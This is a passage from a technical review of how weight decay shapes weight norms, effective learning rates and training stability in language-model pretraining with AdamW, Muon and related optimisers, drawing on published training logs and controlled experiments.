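With a = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight stops at 0.909, where its loss is about 0.004 above the minimum. In a flatter direction, with a = 0.01 and the same c and λ, it stops at 0.091. Apte proves that gradient descent converges to this point from any start if the learning rate η is at most 1/(a + λ) and its sum over all steps is infinite. The point minimises the loss plus an ℓ2 penalty, since the penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent.

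Sign updates, by contrast, do not weaken as the gradient shrinks. At w = 1, the update pushes with strength 1 and the decay pulls with strength 0.1, so the weight reaches the minimum and then oscillates around it in steps of about η. It falls short only if the minimum is outside the box |w| ≤ 1/λ, so with c = 12 and λ = 0.1 it stops at 10.

Apte proves the corresponding result for Muon on the loss ½‖W − A‖², with the Frobenius norm. If the largest singular value of the target A is above 1/λ, the weights never reach A, whatever the momentum or starting point. For example, if A has 12 and 3 on its diagonal and λ is 0.1, the loss stays at 2 or more in the long run. For targets within this limit, Xie and Li's result for convex losses implies that the loss converges to its minimum if the gradients are exact and the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough.

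Noise weakens this advantage. When it dominates, AdamW's average update is roughly the gradient divided by the noise size σ, so the update does shrink near the minimum. Balancing it against decay gives w ≈ ac/(a + λσ), which is the gradient-descent result with λσ in place of λ. With a = 1, c = 1, λ = 0.1 and σ = 10, the weight settles around 0.5, even though the minimum is well inside the box.

Apte proposes decreasing λ in proportion to the learning rate, so that the total pull of decay stays finite. But the objection matters little for scale-invariant weights. If a minimum lies outside the ball, the same matrix scaled down has the same loss and lies inside, so the limit excludes no function the matrix could represent. The KKT condition leads to the same conclusion. At a KKT point on the boundary, a nonzero gradient would need a component along the weights, but the loss gradient for a scale-invariant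 matrix is always perpendicular to the weights. The gradient is therefore zero at every KKT point. The objection matters mainly for weights whose size affects the output, such as the output embedding.

### Two readings of the same rule

The constrained-problem and effective-learning-rate readings describe the same update. The product ηλ is the Frank–Wolfe step size in the first reading, and in the second it sets how far the weights turn per step at equilibrium. Doubling η and halving λ keeps this product the same and doubles the radius of the ball. For a scale-invariant matrix under Signum, Muon or AdamW, the only effect is to double the weights throughout training, provided they also start twice as large. The two runs in which Wen and colleagues kept ηλ the same fit both readings.

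The predictions differ once η and λ change separately:

| Question | If the limit binds | If noise sets the norm |
|---|---|---|
| What is the final size of an entry? | 1/λ for entries with a steady push | about √(η/2λ) |
| What does halving η do to it? | Nothing | Lowers it by 29% |
| How are the entries distributed? | Many sit at ±1/λ | Roughly Gaussian, far inside the box |
| How can λ affect the loss? | By excluding the minimum | By changing how fast the weights turn |

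Most of the evidence from ordinary pretraining favours the noise column. Wen and colleagues saw norms fall as the learning rate η decayed, whereas the limit 1/λ does not depend on η. The evidence for the other column comes mostly from experiments with large λ or exact gradients. On an image classifier, Lion's final training loss began to rise only when λ passed about 0.56, as Chen and colleagues expected to happen once the box of allowed weights no longer contained the minimum. But a larger λ also makes the weights change direction faster, which can raise the loss even if the weights never reach the limit.

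Even where the limit binds, it determines only which solutions are possible, not which of them training will find. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that the zero-loss solutions that Lion-type optimisers with decay can reach are exactly those inside the ball. For each solution, the proof constructs a trajectory that starts there and never moves. The result also concerns zero-loss solutions, whereas pretraining loss on natural text does not reach zero.

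Varying the batch size could separate the two readings. At fixed η and λ, larger batches reduce gradient noise and make AdamW's updates more consistent, so weights with a steady push should grow closer to 1/λ. The pure-noise formula √(η/2λ) does not depend on batch size, so it predicts no change.

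## Norms recorded in real training runs

In theory, a weight norm can grow, level off or fall, depending on the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training, and all three outcomes occur in real runs. The evidence comes from training logs and from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals. Anyone with access to the checkpoints can measure their norms later.

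### Steady growth in T5

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured the Frobenius norm of T5-base's encoder weights, excluding the embeddings, at 104 checkpoints. The encoder is the half of the model that reads the input. Google trained this 220-million-parameter model with AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The norm grew like √t, where t is the training step, with an almost perfect fit (r² = 1.00). Later layers grew faster than earlier ones, but each followed √t.

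Merrill and colleagues compared two explanations for the growth of T5's weight norm. Both assume that each step's length is proportional to η‖W‖, where the learning rate η fell like 1/√t. If the steps point along the weights, the norm could grow as fast as e^√t. If they are at right angles to the weights, each step multiplies the squared norm by 1 + 1/t, so the norm grows like √t. The measured cosine between the steps and the weights peaked at about 0.15 early on and then fell towards zero, which favours the second explanation. The assumption about step length held less well, because with √t growth it implies steps of constant length, but the measured steps slowly got longer.

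The cosine similarity between neighbouring checkpoints quickly approached 1, and Merrill and colleagues took this as a sign that the direction of the weights converges. A growing norm also raises this similarity without convergence, because each step turns the weights less, but small turns can still add up to a large one over a long run.

They also trained 38-million-parameter language models on two small text collections with AdamW at its default λ of 0.01, and the norm grew in all of them. In a further test they varied η and λ over one pass through the data, and strong decay stopped the growth. They place the threshold for λ between 0.001 and 0.01 but also call growth probable at 0.01, so the boundary is rough. One pass through a small collection is also too short to show where the norm would settle.

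### Growth and all-or-nothing attention

Merrill and colleagues studied norm growth because it might affect attention. Attention turns scores into weights the same way the output layer turns scores into probabilities, so two positions that score 1 and 0 get weights of 73% and 27%. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key matrices multiplies the scores by four and raises the first position's weight to 98%. In the limit, as the matrices keep growing, attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it evenly among positions that tie for highest. Merrill and colleagues call a network in this state saturated, and prove that a network approaches it if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate.

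To test whether further weight growth would change real models, researchers multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity in the last layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, but near zero for most untrained models. The 38-million-parameter models reached 1.00, and their attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) split into two groups. Heads in one group attended to about one position, and heads in the other attended to about 41, the average number available.

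The proof does not carry over directly to current models, because weight decay keeps the norm bounded and QK-norm removes the effect of the query and key matrices' size on the scores. But the pressure towards sharp attention can reappear elsewhere. In an early training attempt for *OPEN-1B*, a fault in the low-precision attention code set the query gradients to zero, and the trainable gain in QK-norm grew steadily to compensate. The developers fixed the fault and removed the gain.

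### Falling norms in OLMo 7B

In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024), the T5 study's first author, repeated the measurement on OLMo 7B 0724, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. He measured all the weight matrices except the embeddings, using two averages that remove the effect of model size: the mean absolute value of the entries (the 1-norm divided by their number) and their RMS. Both fell consistently during pretraining, the opposite of the T5 result. Merrill names weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons for the difference, but did not test them.

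As typical weights shrank, a few weights grew larger relative to the rest. The ratio of the largest entry to the median entry rose during training, but this does not show whether the ℓ∞ norm itself grew, since a falling median raises the ratio even if the largest entry stays the same. The ratio of the RMS to the mean absolute value, which is 1 when all entries have the same size and about 1.25 for Gaussian entries, fell at first and began to rise after 40,000 steps. Merrill suspects that the early fall came from training shrinking many weights that started out large.

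On 500 documents, the model's activations, the numbers passed between layers, also shrank overall in most layers, but ten in the embedding layer were far larger than at the start. Merrill suggests that the small activations and the few large outliers may both have made this run unstable. Merrill doesn't test that link, and the post concerns activations as much as weights.

### AdamW and Muon runs with continuous logs

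The clearest published log is probably *OPEN-1B*'s, because it tracks each layer's attention matrices through 400 billion tokens. The run used AdamW with λ = 0.1. The query and key norms levelled off between about 120 and 180 billion tokens, but the value norms kept growing at a slowing rate, and later layers reached larger norms. The output embedding's norm peaked near 100 billion tokens and then declined. The input embedding had no weight decay, yet its norm levelled off at about 250 billion tokens. The learning-rate schedule alone could explain this. In a random walk with the same schedule, about 96% of the growth in the squared norm happens before that point, because later steps are small.

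In Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run, the query, key and value norms in the 32 layers rose and fell with the learning rate. The gradient norms moved in the opposite direction and rose late in training, as expected from scale invariance. Gradient growth near the end of training is therefore not necessarily a sign of instability.

For Muon, Glentis and colleagues recorded one combined norm for all the matrices that Muon updates, in models of 160 and 400 million parameters trained for 20,000 steps. The norm grew considerably without weight decay, but rose and then fell with a weight decay of λ = 0.0125. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 15% of steps and then fell linearly to zero. At a learning rate of η = 0.02, one of those they tried, this weight decay takes about 2,000 steps to act, so the norm had time to follow the falling learning rate. Each curve uses the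 learning rate that worked best for that method, so the gap between the curves may reflect different learning rates as well as weight decay.

### Why some norms rise and others fall

The noise model from the theory explains most of these differences. In *OPEN-1B*, η peaked at 0.00045, which gives an equilibrium RMS of 0.047. The weights started at an RMS of about 0.018. At the peak learning rate, they would need about 11,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens, to approach the equilibrium, which was falling during that time.

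Stepped through this run's schedule, the noise model predicts a turning point at about 120 billion tokens, the lower end of the range in which the query and key norms stopped growing, with an RMS of 0.043. The model does not fit the value matrices, since it predicts the same course for every matrix with the same η and λ. A likely reason is that no normalisation directly follows the value matrices, so their size affects the output and the loss can keep increasing their norms.

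The length of the run matters as well. With the same settings, and the cosine schedule stretched or shortened to fit, the noise model gives these final values:

| Tokens in the run | Final RMS of the entries |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.024 |
| 100 billion | 0.033 |
| 400 billion | 0.032 |
| 4 trillion | 0.018 |

The shortest run ends before the weights have grown much. The longest has enough steps at a low learning rate for the weights to shrink back to where they started. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in one-billion-parameter models with the OLMo 2 design. They trained separate models with AdamW on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and added the Allen Institute's model trained on 4 trillion. Both the Frobenius and the spectral norms were highest at about 100 billion tokens. These norms were measured at the ends of four separate runs, so they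 do not show that any single model's norm peaked there. The settings also differ from OPEN-1B's, so only the general shape is comparable.

The starting value determines whether the norm first rises or falls. With OPEN-1B's settings, weights that started at an RMS of 0.06 would shrink from the beginning because they would already be above equilibrium. That could explain the steady fall in OLMo 7B, particularly if Merrill is right that many of its weights started out large. T5's norm grew as √t until the end of training, which suggests that weight decay was absent or too weak to matter.

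| Model | Optimiser and λ | What was measured | Course of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 220M (Merrill and colleagues) | AdaFactor, λ not given | Frobenius norm of the encoder | Grows like √t |
| Two small text collections, 38M (Merrill and colleagues) | AdamW, 0.01 | Frobenius norm | Grows |
| OLMo 7B 0724 (Merrill) | Not given | Mean absolute value and RMS | Falls |
| *OPEN-1B* | AdamW, 0.1 | Frobenius norm per layer | Queries and keys level off, values keep growing |
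| 1.2B model (Wen and colleagues) | AdamW, λ not given | Frobenius norm per layer | Rises in warmup, then falls |
| 160M and 400M (Glentis and colleagues) | Muon, no decay | Frobenius norm of all matrices together | Grows |
| 160M and 400M (Glentis and colleagues) | MuonW, 0.0125 | Frobenius norm of all matrices together | Rises, then falls |

### What the logs leave out

None of the runs in this table has a curve of the ℓ∞ norm, so a few fast-growing entries could go unnoticed. The closest measurement is Merrill's ratio of the largest to the median entry. Experiments that clip the optimiser's updates do include an ℓ∞ curve.

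In the same way, a flat combined norm can hide large changes in individual matrices. In *OPEN-1B*, the value matrices hold only about 2.3% of the weights in each layer, and the feed-forward matrices hold more than three quarters. If all matrices started with the same RMS entry size and every value matrix then doubled in norm, the combined norm would rise by only 3.4%.

Norms differ between layers in studies that report them separately. In a 12-layer model, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) found that attention norms were nearly identical across layers until about step 4,000, then diverged. The paper interprets this as layers taking on specialised roles. The norms alone cannot confirm that, because a layer's norm would also grow faster if its gradients were merely more consistent.

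Training logs also rarely include the spectral norm. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the relative sizes of the singular values settled early in GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 2 billion parameters, while the matrices kept changing. If those proportions were exactly fixed, the spectral norm would be a constant multiple of the Frobenius norm, so there might be no need to log it separately.

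Their measure can miss a change in the largest singular value. Suppose a matrix has 999 singular values of 1 and one of 3. If the largest doubles to 6, the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is still 0.996. Borodin and colleagues looked at all the singular values of individual attention heads and found outliers and narrow peaks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens or more, but not in the one trained on 20 billion. Zhang and colleagues' theory also assumes that norms always increase, which is true of some of the runs above but not of most of those with weight decay.

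### Why a log cannot show that the norm affects quality

The loss falls during pretraining whether the norm grows, as in T5, or shrinks, as in OLMo 7B. The two models also differ in size, data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the norm. Within a single run, the norm follows the learning rate, which affects the loss directly. Velikanov and colleagues found that an optimiser fed random numbers can reproduce the norm of a real output matrix, so a norm curve may reflect little more than the training settings.

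In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) compared eleven trained GPT-2-style models in several languages. In every model, the norms of the matrices that write into the residual sum tended to rise with depth. To test whether this pattern is useful in itself, they trained new 24-layer models whose starting weights copied it, and compared them with a model that started from standard random weights.

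| Starting weights | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard | 21.68 |
| Copied pattern of norms | 22.06 |
| Copied norms and singular-value shape | 22.24 |
| As above, rescaled to the size of trained weights | 21.93 |

None of the copies beat the standard start. The experiment used mainly one random seed, so small differences between the rows may be chance. It also gives little evidence about the norm later in training, because with λ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay erases most of the starting norm within a few tens of thousands of steps, and these runs lasted 90,000. Training overwrote much of the copied pattern, though not all of it. A stronger test has to change how the optimiser controls the norm throughout training, most simply by switching weight decay off.

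## Experiments that train with and without weight decay

DeepMind's developers saw a training loss about 0.02 lower with weight decay than without it for their 2022 language model Chinchilla, but only in roughly the last fifth of training, and they did not explain the difference. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for an explanation using a model small enough to train many times.

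### Lower training loss and fewer divergences

D'Angelo and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design with AdamW for 50,000 steps (about 3.3 billion tokens), with the weight decay coefficient λ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The learning rate η peaked at 0.0006 and fell tenfold by the end. Both runs with weight decay had a higher loss than the run without it for much of training, but a lower loss at the end.

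Decay helped the model fit the training data itself, rather than reducing overfitting. At every λ the validation loss stayed close to the training loss, both in this model and in one with 774 million parameters. A model that sees almost every text only once has little chance to memorise it. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty had the same effect as decay, and decay also helped gradient descent with momentum, so the benefit did not depend much on the details of AdamW.

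Decay also kept training from diverging in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which developers usually train language models. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format float32 but has 7 fraction bits instead of 23, so neighbouring numbers can differ by almost 1%. With 1,024-token texts and η = 0.001, the bfloat16 runs without decay diverged late in training for all three random seeds and never recovered, while the same setting was stable in float32. Lowering η to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence, but the final loss was higher than with decay at η = 0.001.

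### The same loss curve without decay

D'Angelo and colleagues suspected that weight decay works by raising the effective learning rate, since the same learning rate η rotates smaller weights further. They recorded η/‖W‖ throughout the runs with decay, then trained without decay and chose η at each step to reproduce the recorded ratio, so η had to rise as the norm grew. In float32, the loss curve matched the run with decay throughout. When they instead matched η/‖W‖², the ratio that suits plain gradient descent, the runs diverged very early.

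In bfloat16, the matched runs diverged midway even though their effective learning rate was the same as in a stable run. So decay helps stability in a way that the effective learning rate does not capture. The cause of the divergence may be the larger weights or the larger η, which also applies to parameters outside the weight matrices. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the matching test with a 124-million-parameter Llama-style model. A run without decay, matched to one with λ = 0.1, differed from it by 0.0048 in training loss on average. Its η had to rise to about 0.04 before the final decline to keep up with the growing weight norm. Conversely, when they adjusted η in a run with λ = 0.1 to reproduce the effective learning rate of a run without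 decay, it closely followed that run's loss curve.

For comparison, runs with identical settings differed by 0.011 when only the starting weights changed and by 0.016 when only the order of the data changed. This comparison makes the match look somewhat better than it is, because the matched runs shared their starting weights and data order and therefore much of their noise.

### Why the gain comes late

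D'Angelo and colleagues explain the late gain with a textbook bound for gradient descent on a least-squares problem. After t steps at a constant learning rate, the excess loss is at most about

(1 − ημ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and σ² the strength of the gradient noise. The distance part shrinks faster when η is larger, but the noise part grows with η. If μ is 0.01, then 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 leave 37% of the distance part, and 1,000 steps at η = 0.2 leave only 14%, with twice as much noise. If η then falls towards zero in both runs, most of the noise goes away and the faster run keeps its lead.

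Like the faster run, a run with decay makes more progress but has more noise, because its effective learning rate is higher. The noise hides the progress until η falls. Two further results from D'Angelo and colleagues fit this account. When they continued training from intermediate points with a tiny learning rate, a point that started with a higher loss than another could end with a lower one. When they averaged the weights over recent steps, which also removes noise, runs with different λ were much closer in loss than they had been without averaging.

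Wen and colleagues found the same crossover in validation loss between runs with and without decay that used the same learning-rate schedule. They picture the loss as a river valley, where noise pushes the weights up the steep sides and lasting progress happens along the river. A larger effective step increases both the noise-driven movement and the progress.

If weight decay's gain is present early but hidden by noise, a run that stops before the noise fades should not show it. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 135-million-parameter model by keeping η constant for most of training and lowering it only at the end. The run with λ = 0.1 finished with a higher loss than the run without weight decay when η fell over the last 10% of steps, but a lower loss when η fell over the last 30%. The result of comparing weight-decay settings therefore depends on how the learning-rate schedule ends.

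Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the whole loss curve. One term falls as the sum of effective learning rates grows, and another adds noise at each step, whose effect gradually fades over later steps. After fitting its seven constants to four runs with and without decay, they predicted four other runs with a typical error of 0.013. The same formula had an error of 0.024 when they used η instead of the effective learning rate.

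### The accumulated effective learning rate

Glentis and colleagues build their analysis of Muon on the same sum, which they call the accumulated effective learning rate:

C_T = η₀/‖W₀‖ + η₁/‖W₁‖ + … + η_{T−1}/‖W_{T−1}‖

They prove that it limits how far a matrix can move between any two steps s and T:

‖W_T − W_s‖ / max(‖W_s‖, ‖W_T‖) ≤ √p (C_T − C_s)

Here p is the smaller dimension of the matrix. The Frobenius norm of an unscaled Muon update is at most √p, so the length of a step relative to the weights is at most √p·η/‖W‖. The bound adds up these maximum relative lengths, since the weights cannot end up farther from where they started than the distance they travelled. For scale-invariant matrices, a similar bound limits how much the loss can change.

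The sum's growth rate depends on the norm. In the example below, a matrix starts at norm 10 and takes steps of length 0.1. The total of each step's length divided by the current norm is proportional to C_T.

| What happens to the norm | Sum after 30,000 steps | Sum after 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 300 | 600 |
| Grows like √t (tangential steps) | 200 | 329 |
| Grows like t (outward steps) | 5.7 | 6.4 |

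If the weights start at norm 10 and every step has length 0.1 and points outward, the norm after t steps is 10 + 0.1t, so the relative length of a step is 1/(100 + t). The sum of these relative lengths over T steps grows like the logarithm of T, and each doubling of the training length adds only about 0.69. With weight decay the norm has a ceiling, so each step adds at least a fixed amount and the sum grows at least in proportion to T. Glentis and colleagues prove both results for a constant η. Logarithmic growth is a worst case, and their example with an exponential loss reaches it.

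When Glentis and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model for 100,000 steps at constant η, the differences in accumulation were smaller than in the worst case. Weight decay does not keep the effective learning rate constant either. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that for Muon with weight decay and a constant η, the effective learning rate falls rapidly while the norm is still growing.

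A higher learning rate cannot make up for missing decay, because it also makes the norm grow faster. With tangential steps, the norm after many steps is roughly proportional to η√t, so η cancels out of the ratio η/‖W‖. In the example above, making the steps 16 times as long raises the relative step length after 30,000 steps only from 0.0050 to 0.0058.

Glentis and colleagues found the same in the 160-million-parameter model, which they trained for 20,000 steps (about 10.5 billion tokens). Without decay, raising η 16-fold increased C_T only from 0.165 to 0.190. With decay, C_T increased with η and reached 0.3 to 0.4 in the best runs. These runs had a validation perplexity of 21.98 to 22.02, against 22.49 for the best run without decay. The difference is about 0.02 in loss, close to what the Chinchilla developers had seen. Because Glentis and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each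 value of λ, a badly chosen η is unlikely to explain the gap.

The bound means that a matrix with a small sum cannot have moved far, but a large sum does not guarantee progress, because the matrix may have stepped back and forth and ended where it began. In the short-decline experiment of Liu and colleagues, for example, the run with decay kept a higher effective learning rate than the run without it and still finished with a higher loss.

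### Large and small norms at the same speed

Weight decay changes both the size of the weights and how fast their direction changes (the effective learning rate), so comparing training with and without it cannot show that small weights help on their own. An experiment that separates the two effects has to change the norm while keeping the effective learning rate the same.

The two runs in which Wen and colleagues kept ηλ the same came close to this, with nearly equal losses despite a twofold difference in norm. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider version of this test in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, training a 164-million-parameter model with all 25 combinations of five learning rates and five values of λ, on up to 100 billion tokens. Late in training, runs with the same ηλ had nearly the same loss. Five of these runs had an ηλ of 0.0001,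 with η between about 0.00024 and 0.0039. By the equilibrium formula, their norms should differ by up to a factor of 16.

Over roughly the first 5 billion tokens, the loss depended on η alone. Runs that start with equally large weights have effective learning rates proportional to η, and λ matters only once the norm has had time to move towards equilibrium. This takes about 5,000 steps when ηλ is 0.0001 and longer when it is smaller. With batches 16 times as large, 100 billion tokens took only about 12,500 steps, and the loss depended on η alone until the end. When Li and colleagues began with small batches and switched to large ones partway through, the product rule held again, so the number of steps mattered rather than the batch size.

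The same experiments give direct evidence against making smaller norms a goal. When η stayed constant, the loss levelled off near 1.96 + 9.26(ηλ)^0.46. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 at η = 0.001 shrinks the equilibrium norm by 29%, but by this formula it raises the final loss by about 0.05. The exponent is close to one half, so the loss above 1.96 is roughly proportional to the angle the weights turn per step.

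Liu and colleagues rescaled the weights to a chosen norm at every step after warmup and set the learning rate η so that η/‖W‖ followed the same schedule in every run. η and the norm rose steadily in some runs and fell or oscillated in others. They made 26 comparisons with AdamW, Muon and Signum, on models of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The median difference in loss was 0.0025, and none exceeded 0.005.

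In another experiment, they matched the norm to that of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training and then made it grow faster, using the same η schedule in both runs. The run with the larger late norm had the lower final loss. Its effective learning rate was just as high early on, when fast progress helped, and fell further at the end, when reducing noise helped.

The match depended on the model design. Without QK-norm, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052, and it rose to 0.018 when Liu and colleagues also fixed the gains of the remaining normalisation layers. Fixing the gains brings the model closer to exact scale invariance, yet it made the match worse, so scale invariance alone cannot explain why the loss follows the effective learning rate. Trainable gains may let the model compensate when a matrix changes size, which would take some time. This fits another result from Liu and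 colleagues, in which the difference grew from 0.0028 to 0.0075 when η and the norm oscillated 32 times during training instead of twice. They regard the mechanism as unknown. They also limit their conclusion to the loss, since two models with the same loss can still differ in their weights and later performance.

### How much decay works best

The best weight-decay coefficient λ depends on the length of training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 124-million-parameter models with λ at 0, 0.1 and 0.5. With AdamW, Signum and Lion, λ = 0.5 beat AdamW's usual 0.1 at every length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens. For most optimisers, training without decay was clearly worse than training with λ = 0.1, and the gap widened in longer runs. The weight norm grew more when λ was smaller.

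However, Semenov and colleagues kept η fixed while they changed λ. Once the norm has settled, raising λ fivefold has much the same effect on the loss as raising η fivefold, so part of the advantage of λ = 0.5 in short runs may be due to η being too low. They also found that, in models of 124, 210 and 720 million parameters, Muon with decay on all parameters did much better than the original version, which does not decay its weight matrices. They attribute this mainly to the decay, but the original version also uses a separate learning rate for those matrices.

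*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) also found that the best λ depends on training length, in models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and again changing only λ. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the best value was between 0.5 and 1.0. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 beat 0.3 and 1.0 in a one-billion-parameter model. A possible explanation is that a short run needs fast progress, while a long one has time to change the weights' direction more slowly and accumulate less noise.

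In Han and colleagues' experiments, values of λ below 0.1 hardly changed the loss. At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the norm takes about 50,000 steps to respond, so a run can end before weak decay has much effect. Strong decay acts much sooner, and at λ = 10 the loss became substantially worse.

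## Experiments in which weight decay shrinks the norm too far

Too much weight decay can make training unstable, because each step has a larger effect on a scale-invariant matrix as its norm shrinks. Decay of ordinary strength may also do milder harm late in training. The norm shrinks as the learning rate η falls, and this shrinkage cancels part of the slowdown that the lower learning rate should bring.

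### Why a small norm is sensitive

The loss depends on a scale-invariant matrix only through its direction, so the effect of a step depends on the angle it turns the matrix. Suppose that near a minimum, turning the matrix by a small angle θ (in radians) raises the loss by ½ρθ². A step of length d perpendicular to a matrix of norm r turns it by about d/r, so it raises the loss by about ½(ρ/r²)d². The curvature with respect to distance is therefore ρ/r², and the gradient is proportional to 1/r. Halving the norm doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature without changing the function the model computes.

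Curvature limits the learning rate η that gradient descent can use. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½hx², and each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.01 and h = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. With h = 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends farther away. The boundary is h = 2/η, which is 200 here. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the most curved direction, and gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness is at most 2/η.

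Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turn this threshold into a minimum norm. They define ρ as the squared norm of a matrix times its sharpness, which is the sharpness it would have at norm 1. The condition ρ/‖W‖² ≤ 2/η then becomes

‖W‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 800, the critical norm is 2. At norm 3 the sharpness is about 89, below the limit of 200, and at norm 1.5 it is about 356. The sharpness of the whole network is at least that of any one matrix, so the network exceeds the limit if even one matrix shrinks too far.

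Li, Zhou and Xu present this as a complement to the usual explanation of loss spikes, that the learning rate is too high. For a scale-invariant matrix under gradient descent, the two explanations give the same condition, because the inequality can be rewritten as η/‖W‖² ≤ 2/ρ, a limit on the effective learning rate that van Laarhoven defined for gradient descent. Their explanation usefully adds that weight decay alone can push a run over the limit while η stays constant.

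### Loss spikes under strong decay

Li, Zhou and Xu trained a 187-million-parameter Llama-style Transformer on 100 billion tokens, varying only the weight decay coefficient λ, which they set to 0, 0.5 or 1. They used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and clipped the gradient to a norm of at most 1. Loss spikes became more frequent as λ rose. The two nonzero values are high for a run this long, with more than 500 tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues found such high values best only in much shorter runs.

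Li, Zhou and Xu found the same pattern in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they trained on small images using stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate. When they manually shrank only its scale-invariant weights, the sharpness rose steeply, as the 1/r² rule predicts.

In their clearest controlled test, they trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used η = 0.003 and λ between 0 and 0.03, and compared no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. Stronger decay made the spikes worse in both normalised networks, but the network without normalisation had none. In a similar small network, decaying only the output layer, which has no normalisation after it, also produced no pronounced spikes. The spikes therefore need both normalisation and decay on the weights that normalisation makes scale-invariant.

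They also tested how well the critical norm predicts spikes. For this they replaced the sharpness with the curvature along the gradient, because that is the direction in which the step goes. To second order, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by

−η‖g‖² (1 − ηh/2)

where g is the gradient and h the curvature along it. The loss rises if ηh is above 2. Over 100 random seeds per setting, the norm had crossed the corresponding boundary before 606 of 615 instabilities, and no crossing was a false alarm.

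This 98.5% success rate is weaker evidence for the role of the norm than it seems. The norm is below the boundary exactly when ηh is above 2, so the test mostly confirms that the second-order formula predicts when the loss will rise. A matrix can also cross the boundary because ρ grows, even if its norm stays the same. Li, Zhou and Xu left crossings shorter than 200 steps out of their plots of individual runs. The experiments that switch decay or normalisation on and off are better evidence that the shrinking norm causes the spikes.

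The theory applies less directly to Transformers, because their feed-forward matrices write into the residual sum and so are not exactly scale-invariant. Li, Zhou and Xu do not claim that their boundary describes Transformers. They trained a four-layer Transformer on a toy task, copying the token that follows a "3", and found that the direction of greatest curvature lay mostly in the feed-forward matrices. Switching off decay for those matrices removed most of the spikes. In the 187-million-parameter model, the same change made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss. Their evidence for a link between decay and spikes in Transformers is that stronger decay brought more spikes under all five normalisation designs they tried on the toy task.

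The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but the Transformers used AdamW. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, which grows like 1/r as the matrix shrinks. The curvature that matters for AdamW's stability therefore grows like 1/r instead of 1/r², and the critical norm should be proportional to η instead of √η. Shrinking the norm still brings training closer to the stability threshold, but the worked value of 2 would not apply to AdamW. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the notion of sharpness to other optimisers, including spectral gradient descent, which is related to Muon.

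These results are compatible with those of D'Angelo and colleagues, whose bfloat16 runs diverged without decay and were stable with it, because training can fail with either too little or too much decay. Without decay, the weights or the learning rate had grown too large for low-precision arithmetic, whereas with λ at 0.5 or more the weights were so small that ordinary steps changed their direction too much.

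### How close pretraining comes to the threshold

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when small networks are trained with gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, the stability threshold, and hovers there while the loss keeps falling. This regime is known as the edge of stability. Moderate shrinkage of the norm would be harmless if ordinary pretraining stayed far below the threshold, but these small networks did not.

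Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same regime in language models of 43 to 787 million parameters. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs. Comparing the sharpness directly with 2/η doesn't work here, because AdamW rescales the gradient and the curvature differs from batch to batch.

They replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation that matches its slope and curvature at that point. They first cancelled the negative curvature, which makes training on the approximation diverge at any learning rate. Then they simulated training on the approximation with learning rates above and below the real one. In one example, the simulated weights stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At many checkpoints, the critical learning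 rate, above which the simulated weights diverge, was close to the one in use, so these runs were at the edge of stability.

Real training stayed stable at these points even though its approximation was on the verge of diverging, so reaching the threshold is not enough to cause a spike. The critical norm is better treated as a warning level. Runs can also go well past the threshold. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate was on average about a tenth of the one in use, and the final loss was worse than at lower peaks.

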